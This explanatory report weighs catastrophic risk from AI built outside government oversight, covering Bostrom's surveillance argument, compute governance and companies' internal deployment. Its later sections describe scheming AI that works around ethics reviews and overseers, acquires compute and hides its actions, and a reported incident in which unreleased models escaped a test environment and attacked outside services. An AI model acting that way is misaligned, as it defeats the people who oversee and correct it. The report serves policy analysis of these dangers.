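# Powerful AI built by non-state groups outside government oversight: the catastrophic risk, and whether state control reduces it

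## Who the groups are, what building powerful AI takes, and what state control means

The disputed claim is that groups that no government monitors could build artificial intelligence (AI) that causes a catastrophe, and that state control over AI development would reduce this danger.

"Catastrophe" here means harm to a large fraction of humanity, up to extinction. Some people who make the claim are worried about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others worry about nearer-term systems, such as one that helps a few people design a pathogen. They also differ over whom they fear. An unsupervised group is any non-state developer whose AI work no government authority sees or can stop. This includes a terrorist cell and a registered company in a country with no AI law. A hidden project is AI development that someone deliberately conceals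 from the authorities, and states can run these too.

### The groups

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, drew up an early list of who might build a malevolent AI on purpose. It has eleven entries: militaries, governments, corporations, villains who want to rule the world, hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers who want to secure their funding. They called the list far from complete and attached no probabilities to it. The first two entries, militaries and governments, are not unsupervised groups, so anyone who cites the list in favour of state control has to account for them.

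Sorting the non-state groups that might build powerful AI by legality and intent is more useful than listing types of group. Terrorists and doomsday cults break the law and want to cause mass harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), chronically failing states are significantly more likely to host and produce transnational terrorist groups. This is a problem for state control, because the governments nearest to such groups are often the least able to exercise it. It helps that the most powerful clusters of AI chips are elsewhere, in the United States and China, as Chan points out in *AI risks from non-state actors*.

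Chan groups criminal organisations with terrorists, but their motives differ. Criminals want money or protection from the law, and most would have little to gain from a catastrophe, so they would be more likely to cause one by accident than on purpose. His examples also concern using ready-made models, which anyone can rent for a few hundred dollars, rather than building them, which is harder. Copying someone else's model and altering it falls between the two.

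Researchers who make something dangerous out of conviction or carelessness may break no law. As an example of conviction, Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who holds that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. But holding that view is very different from building a dangerous system, and the people they quote are famous scientists and executives, not a hidden group. Carelessness seems more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a team that publishes a model with biological capabilities because it expects medical benefits. If many teams could publish such a model and only one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, that team can release it and so decide for everyone.

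Volunteer networks write and share AI code in public, usually lawfully, and often have no managers whom a regulator could summon. In 2023 one open-source project turned OpenAI's then-new GPT-4 model into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or hack computers. Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that open code lets more people find and repair faults, but also lets more people turn a safe program into a harmful one.

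Lawful companies that nobody inspects differ from the other groups because everyone knows where they are, though outsiders can't see much of their work. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work. Its research priorities include infrastructure to alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold, which suggests that authorities often cannot tell at present.

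Company secrecy is mostly legal. Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that patents, copyright, trade secrets or an appeal to national security can protect a malicious developer as well as an honest one, and they treated secrecy and the lack of expert oversight as the two conditions that most help a dangerous project. They were encouraged by the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit with over $1 billion in pledges. Nine years later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed OpenAI among the companies that explicitly aim to build AI better than humans at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards such AI as an extinction threat.

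These groups are not sharply separated. Qi Haotian, who replies to Chan in the same exchange of American and Chinese essays, thinks that dividing actors into state and non-state is too simple, because companies, research communities and individual developers often stand between state regulation and non-state use.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Deliberate misuse is the easiest route to picture. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international report, argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that once a recipe for a rogue AI exists and many people have access to it, one or a few genocidal people are enough to build one. He uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that acts on its own and could do catastrophic harm. Misuse doesn't require a rogue AI, because a system that only gives advice could still help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

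Loss of control means that an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This can happen without bad intentions. Bengio describes how a military preparing for cyberwar, or a company fighting for market share, might give its system more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better. In his scenario, the system pursues the goal its makers set by adopting subgoals they never thought of, such as acquiring more computing power, and humans may become an obstacle. Researchers try to prevent this through alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people want. They disagree about how likely the failure is. Barnett and Scher treat loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Bengio claims only that such a system could arise, and he calls the severity of the resulting harm unknown.

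In a seizure of power, the AI does what its owners want, and the harm comes from their aims. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a small group that combines AI surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons to take and keep control of a society without needing millions of willing officials. Such a regime might even survive the death of its dictator, when many others have fallen. The groups they have in mind are governments and corporations. A cult in hiding is poorly placed to seize power this way, since it would need data centres and a great deal of data about the population.

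In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin rates stable worldwide totalitarianism as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, though he says these scores rest on intuition. In one of his scenarios, a state needs surveillance to stop rogue groups from using dangerous AI. The surveillance prevents this misuse, but it then spreads to other purposes and makes tyranny possible.

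Barnett and Scher also list war between great powers as a danger. Non-state groups matter less to that danger, but it is a serious concern for any plan in which governments race each other. The routes also need different remedies. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI providers check who their customers are, which would hinder a terrorist but wouldn't help if a company lost control of its own model.

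### What goes into a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Inference is running the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

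Making a model from scratch takes chips, methods, data and skilled people. Bengio and colleagues describe the work in stages. Developers first gather and clean a very large amount of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. This stage uses less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though matching its abilities later may cost less.

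Algorithmic progress lowers the computing power needed for a given capability, so a limit on computing power that blocks dangerous models today may not block them in a few years. Recent models also do better when they work through intermediate steps before answering, which shifts some of the need for computing power from training a model to running it. A group that obtained a trained model's weights would therefore still need chips to get the most out of them.

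The usual unit of computing power, or compute, is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a four followed by 24 zeros) to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Analysts compare different makes of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that sells for more than $20,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent. It estimates that two data centres Amazon built with the AI company Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. The totals are growing fast. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes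 these data, put shipments of Google's TPU chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Developers also rent chips, so a regulator who counted only the chips a company owns could miss much of the computing power it uses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers only use.

Most plans for controlling AI start with the chips, because they are physical objects made by a few companies. Methods spread as ideas, data can be copied, and people change jobs. Regulation that tracks and limits chips and large training runs is called compute governance. Scher and colleagues think it is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability, needs thousands of them. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, in his reply to Chan, is more doubtful, noting that computers lack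 the large, distinctive footprint that makes other weapons technology easier to police. Policing is easier at large scale, because a building full of chips is much harder to hide than a few racks.

### Four rungs of state control

State control means any government power over AI development. The proposed powers can be roughly ordered by strength, and the weakest is reporting. A developer tells an authority what it is training and how its tests went, but doesn't need permission. The authority learns about the work but cannot stop it.

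Licensing with inspection adds that power. A developer must get approval before it trains or releases a model above some level, and officials may come in and check. Pistono and Yampolskiy proposed something similar, a board of experts that would judge whether each research proposal might lead to a system with general abilities like a human's. They thought the board was very unlikely to stop such work altogether, but expected it to at least slow the work down.

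A state-run project is a stronger form of control, in which a government takes charge of development. In the version Barnett and Scher examine, the United States races to build superintelligence, keeps it from rivals and terrorists, and uses its lead to suppress competing projects elsewhere. Other writers prefer a joint project of many countries.

The strictest form of state control is an international halt. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted an agreement for one, with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. This hardware limit is consistent with the training limits, because sixteen H100s, each running at a realistic rate of about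 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because algorithmic progress would otherwise make the limits less effective.

Each rung gives the state more power than the one below it, but a state-run project may build the very thing that a halt forbids. An argument for one can therefore be an argument against the other. Barnett and Scher want a halt and call the American project reckless. They rated four possible futures against the dangers they care about:

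| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| American state-run project | High | Low | High | High |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who already expect superintelligence to end in disaster, and someone with other expectations would fill in the cells differently. The misuse rating is "low" everywhere except under light regulation, so on these ratings a person who worries only about terrorists has no reason to prefer a halt over a state-run project. The ratings do give a very strong reason to anyone who worries about loss of control.

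The table has no row for licensing. Scher and colleagues reject it, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so an inspector would not know what to approve. That objection is strong against licences for superintelligence but much weaker against a licence that requires a company to protect its weights from theft, which an inspector can check.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes strict control over rogue groups but no halt to AI development. It would keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from these groups, while governments continued to use AI to strengthen their economies and armies. Governments would also deter any single state from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

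## The case that hidden groups are a catastrophic danger only states can stop

The best-known argument for using state power against small groups comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an essay mostly about bombs and diseases. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, not careful policy.

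### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In the imagined case, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have no good way to contain the idea. If he kept quiet, other physicists would soon think of it too, and if he warned them, he would spread it. If a government banned nuclear physics, physicists would wonder why, and some would guess the reason. Nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities.

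From this he draws a general hypothesis. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

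- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

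He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and that no punishment would deter them. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The argument depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is a guess.

A technology can be harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb and still threaten civilisation if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

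Besides small groups, his scheme covers dangers from powerful states that gain by striking first and from millions of people who each do a little harm, as with climate change. In a footnote, he groups the race to build superintelligence with the dangers from powerful actors, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Using his argument against hidden AI groups therefore extends it to a case he did not chiefly have in mind.

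### Why he ends up with surveillance

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out milder remedies. Halting all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the secret. Threats of punishment fail against people who don't mind dying. Restricting materials works well if they are rare, like enriched uranium, but not if they are everywhere, like glass.

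That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which states would monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. It also leaves global governance, because an attack from a single country that refused to police its people could kill billions elsewhere. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Such a system would take many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be as short as hours or days. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

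Bostrom acknowledges that this would be dangerous, and calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". Surveillance could help despots survive, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, but doesn't claim to know whether they would hold. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers it a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but doesn't judge whether either would be good overall. He would start with smaller steps, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

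### The arithmetic of many actors

If each of N actors independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives a striking example. In a world of ten billion people, 500 have access to a "doomsday button", and each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. Since 0.99^500 is about 0.007, somebody presses it within the decade with a probability of about 99%. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

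| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster in a decade |
|---|---|
| 500 people, 1% each, independent | 99% |
| 500 people, 1% each, but all press or none do | 1% |
| 500 people, with even odds that everyone's risk is 2% or that it is zero | 50% |
| 10 people, 1% each, independent | 10% |
| 500 people, 0.01% each, independent | 5% |

The second row is an extreme case, as if all the buttons shared one switch. The third is closer to the situation with AI. Groups that build on the same published methods and open-weight models would share many of the same faults, and nobody knows how bad those faults are. This lowers the chance of at least one disaster below Torres's figure, but also means that several disasters could happen together. The last row is not very comforting either, because the same 5% risk repeated for ten decades comes to 39%.

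Access matters as much as independence. Torres gives all 500 people the same working button, whereas real groups differ enormously in money, skill and hardware. Suppose that ten of the 500 each have a 50% chance of pressing the button and the other 490 have none. The average is still 1%, and a disaster is slightly more likely than before. But police could remove the danger completely by finding and stopping those ten, whereas stopping any ten people in Torres's version would make almost no difference. The calculation therefore supports watching everybody, rather than ordinary detective work, only if the risk is spread across everybody instead of concentrated in a few people.

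### Accidents and good intentions

Torres chose to have the button-pushers act by mistake because most terrorists want something that requires people to go on living. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Torres adds in *Agential Risks* (2016) that someone who wanted human extinction would have to be willing both to die and to kill everyone else, and no notable group has been willing to do both. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, expected its own members to survive. Far more people could cause a disaster by accident. Staff make mistakes even in highly regulated government laboratories. One American laboratory contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Torres applies the same reasoning to AI as it becomes more accessible.

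A government project can go wrong in the same way. Bostrom recalls the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which scientists predicted a blast of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. State control can reduce the number of people who could make such an error, but those who remain can still make it.

Well-meaning people can also cause harm when they disagree about whether to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who could each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent wants to act only if the step does good on balance, but estimates its value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one agent overestimates its value enough to think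 it does good.

In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step beneficial. By the same formula, the chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the example is malicious, selfish or even biased on average. In a real case, any one of many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two because he thought they could do little harm and would be good for hunting.

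Agents who know about the curse can correct for it. According to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people often wrongly assume that the curse affects all agents. Bostrom and his co-authors make a similar point. In one version of their model, an agent who knows of three others should act only if the estimated value of acting is above 1, rather than above zero. But this correction normally requires some idea of how many others are in the same position, which is very hard to get when projects are hidden from one another.

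A simpler solution is for everyone to defer to a law or a vote. But national law solves only part of the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of a project will allow it, and the curse then applies among countries. This is one of the better arguments for international rules. As an objection to their own advice, Bostrom and colleagues point out that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that a rule of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War.

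### Why AI might be a black ball

A trained model is easier to copy than a nuclear bomb, because every bomb needs its own uranium, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. If a dangerous model is released openly or stolen, the N in the formula may therefore jump from the few groups able to build one to the many able to obtain and run it.

AI may also give dangerous people skills they lack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries most about biology. Quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that the unskilled ones might have had the most to gain from AI that makes it easier to kill many people. Anthropic sells AI and lobbies over its regulation, so Amodei isn't neutral, but the point doesn't rest on his word alone. One contributor to *Prioritization of Risks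 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects that AI could both let non-experts make existing weapons and help experts make new ones. In the arithmetic above, the first effect would raise the number of actors, and the second would raise the damage each could do.

The danger specific to AI is that a group could lose control of its system without wanting to hurt anyone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough resources and permissions to escape human control. Misalignment or a simple malfunction could then set off the disaster. The playbook speculates that most paths from such a state eventually end in loss of control. This claim is theoretical and isn't based on real cases. If it is even roughly right, though, the few people who would destroy civilization on purpose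 matter much less to the case, because ordinary carelessness would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A large company could be just as careless as a hidden group. But if a hidden group loses control of its AI, the authorities may first learn that the system exists from the damage it causes.

### Keeping chips, weights and services from rogue actors

The nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* responds to these worries with a much narrower policy than Bostrom's. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single person who unleashes a capable AI could cause a disaster. The threats of sabotage meant to restrain governments may not deter terrorists, so the plan has three parts that aim to limit what terrorists can do.

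The first is chips. Governments should know where the most powerful AI chips are and keep them out of the wrong hands, for example by licensing exports, much as they control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The second is weights, which developers must protect from outside hackers and their own employees. The third is safeguards on public AI services. A rogue actor who can't build or steal a model may still be able to rent one, so the model should refuse dangerous requests and the provider should check its customers.

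Each part covers a gap in the others. Chip controls don't stop a terrorist from using an AI model through an ordinary customer account, and a model's refusals offer little protection once someone has its weights and can retrain it. The approach is also far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, since officials would mainly monitor chip makers, data centres and AI companies.

But Bostrom says this kind of remedy works only while the key materials are rare. Powerful AI chips are rare now, more like enriched uranium than glass. If algorithmic progress made it possible to build a catastrophic system on ordinary computers, governments would have to choose between much closer surveillance and living with the risk. People who agree with the rest of the argument may still disagree about how long building such a system will require rare chips, and therefore about how much state power they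 would accept.

### What has to be true

Without the thought experiments, the case needs four premises:

1. Unsupervised groups can get the dangerous capability, whether by building it, copying it or stealing it.
2. Some of these groups would use it for mass harm, or would mishandle it.
3. One success is enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. States can prevent that success, and nobody else can.

The first two are empirical, and evidence about costs, chips, leaked models and the past behaviour of violent groups bears on them directly. The third is also empirical, but it concerns systems that may not exist yet, so the evidence is bound to be thinner. It also depends on defences, because an AI that could overwhelm the world of 2020 might do much less once governments and companies have stronger systems of their own. One engineered pandemic might well be enough to cause a catastrophe, but one cyberattack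 usually would not be.

The fourth premise contains two empirical claims, about what states can do and whether anyone else could do it. It also rests on a value judgement that prevention justifies the loss of freedom and the increase in state power. Evidence about AI cannot settle that judgement on its own, and Bostrom leaves the question open.

The third and fourth premises are also in tension. Suppose that 500 groups try to cause a disaster, that one success is enough, and that the police stop each attempt with a probability of 99%. By Torres's arithmetic, at least one attempt almost certainly succeeds. This is why Bostrom asks for extremely reliable policing, and why merely good policing would not prevent disaster in his worst cases. If there were only five such groups, merely good policing would still help a lot, since the chance of at least one attempt succeeding would be about 5%.

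Doubts about the four premises also compound. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole case only a 41% chance. That could still justify a good deal of state action, because the possible harm is so large, but it is a weaker claim than saying that only states can prevent disaster.

### Fewer dangerous people

There is also a philosophical objection to the claim that only states can stop hidden groups. Bostrom largely takes as given the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, but several of his readers think it should be studied and reduced. Torres asks readers to compare a world full of doomsday weapons and peaceful people with a world that has one such weapon and a population of psychopaths. The first is probably safer, despite having far more weapons. Torres therefore wants governments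 to study which kinds of people might want to use which technologies.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's framework. The first is to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the catastrophic ones. The second is to shrink the residual, the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises many of them. He names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. However, a novel is weak evidence for a claim about real extremists, and Ćirković gives no figures. A good map of catastrophic technologies would also help someone looking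 for one.

Bostrom had already considered changing people's motives and expected little from it. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause such a catastrophe, might cut the risk from small groups by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take. If the number could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each of the four powers of ten in that range equally likely, then cutting the residual from 10,000 people to 5,000 removes only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7.5% of the risk.

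The result is different when very few people have access. If ten people each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 10%, and removing five of them halves it. Bostrom accepts something like this for a technology's early years, when using it still takes special equipment and expertise, and thinks screening laboratory staff could make a real difference then. Powerful AI is arguably still at that stage. But screening for malice would do little about carelessness because, as Torres notes, there seems to be no link between good character and avoiding mistakes.

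## The case that the unsupervised developers are the leading companies

Some critics of the AI industry accept that non-state groups could build a catastrophic AI, but worry about the leading companies rather than cults and cartels. A few lawful companies already have the chips, the staff and the most capable models, and no cult has anything comparable. Several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the development of powerful AI as mostly private, with minimal oversight.

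This case is slightly overstated, at least in the United States. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the Trump administration's current approach already amounts to approving advanced models before their release. The argument is stronger when applied to what companies do with models before release, or with models they never release. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

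### Models that only the company uses

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the fullest account in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, in-house for over a year. Delay can be a sign of caution, and Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for using the early version of Voice Engine for safety research.

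People who hold this view worry that a company whose AI can do the work of its own researchers might gain more by using it than by selling it, especially since a sale also gives rivals a useful tool. One start-up, Safe Superintelligence, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so the public may never see the models that come before it. The biggest companies have so far continued to sell their models as well as use them.

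Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. A company has less need to protect customers and its reputation when only its own staff use a model. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives researchers a reason to do without them. Some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may have permissions that no customer's model would get, such as access to the company's secret methods or the ability to change the code that trains its successor.

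Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence shows whether companies are careless with their internal systems. They argue from incentives, and part of their complaint is that outsiders can't check the argument.

### Automated research and loss of control

In Stix and colleagues' first scenario, a company assigns an AI system to AI research. The system helps to build a better one, which takes over the research and builds a better one still. They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that developers need only a third as much compute to get the same result one year later. If automated research raised this to ninefold a year, a year's progress at the old rate would take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. This would double the speed of progress, although Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. Tripling the speed would mean 27-fold improvement a year, and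 a year's progress at the old rate would then take four months.

At either speed, staff would have less time to test each system before the next one replaced it. That matters if some systems are scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In one example, a company tells a system to improve AI research. The system runs into ethics reviews, legal delays and people who want to change its instructions. Working around these obstacles gets results, so training reinforces this behavior. Over time the system acquires more computing power and hides more of what it does, until the developers can no longer regain control.

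For this story to happen, the company has to grant broad permissions, the system has to learn a lasting habit of evading people, and the monitoring has to miss it. But parts of it no longer look far-fetched. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an incident in July 2026 in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

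Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent testing failures at leading companies on faulty test environments. He thinks years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures, and that the models did not outsmart the people overseeing them. If he is right, the failures are weak evidence of scheming, but still quite good evidence that wealthy, expert companies can be careless with unreleased models. The previous section's argument about accidents requires only that carelessness.

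### Power that outsiders cannot see

The second scenario is a seizure of power, which a large company is much better placed to attempt than a cult in hiding. Stix and colleagues suppose that a company makes very fast progress through better software alone. It would not need to build new data centres or buy unusual numbers of chips, so outsiders would miss the usual signs. Compute governance would therefore work less well against a leading company that already has its chips than against a newcomer that needs to buy them.

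In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. A traditional coup requires many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. This group could instead use AI for the planning, persuasion and hacking. Power could also shift gradually, without a plot, to whoever controlled one company's AI if a government came to depend on it for its most important work.

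A coup that relies on AI is more plausible in a country whose armed forces already use it heavily, because the plotters could take over automated weapons. Where soldiers still have to agree to follow orders, software alone would probably not be enough to seize power.

### The cryptography disclosure

AI companies have already learned something dangerous in private. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that over the preceding months their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings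 were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

Three days earlier, the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal cybersecurity offices had revealed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The officials had concluded, "in consultation with" those companies, that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told the operators of the government's most secret networks to immediately speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

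As far as outsiders can tell, the companies behaved well, and publishing the methods would have helped attackers. But the government seems to have found out because two companies chose to tell it, and neither mentioned a law requiring them to. Without the dates, the public cannot check whether the companies acted "promptly". Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have applied too late, because these models were still unreleased.

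Two companies made such discoveries separately, which also suggests that a third could. The third might prefer to keep its discoveries secret. Stix and colleagues had quoted a comparison between an early lead in AI and the advantage that codebreakers gave their side in wartime, and by late 2026 that comparison had become more literal.

Telling the government did not ensure that the public would learn the details. Soghoian (2026), who works on privacy and security, wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understood it, the people who knew them were sworn to secrecy. Everyone else had to guess, and one respected engineer tried to infer which algorithms were affected from those flagged in the NSA's guidance. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed switch that could take down important systems. He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them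 secret to exploit them, though he had no evidence that it had. With a legal duty to report, the government would no longer rely on companies' goodwill to learn of such weaknesses, but the public would still rely on the government to disclose them.

### Inspectors and pacing

People who hold this view propose remedies ranging from a few inspectors to confiscation. Under any of them, officials would need to watch only a few companies with known addresses, which is a practical advantage over the surveillance that Bostrom considered.

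Stix and colleagues address their own proposals to the companies. They want each company to:

- test systems for scheming before staff start to use them
- limit who may use them and for what
- set up an internal board and a technical team to oversee their use
- share key facts about them with selected officials
- plan for emergencies together with the government.

An internal board could catch a careless team, but it would be much less effective against the company's own leaders, who are the danger in the second scenario and would probably choose the board's members.

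Outside inspection would help more with that, and it has precedents in other industries. An American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must then keep to the quantity and the number of people exposed that it reported. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use. A milder proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

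Some of the pressure for government action comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

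IFP examined each claim and found the first uncertain but supported by data, although it is much less clear whether automation is already speeding up AI progress. The other two depend more on qualitative arguments. IFP also called "pacing" vague and proposed a definition in which the government would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, or to putting existing AI to wider use. Under this definition, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

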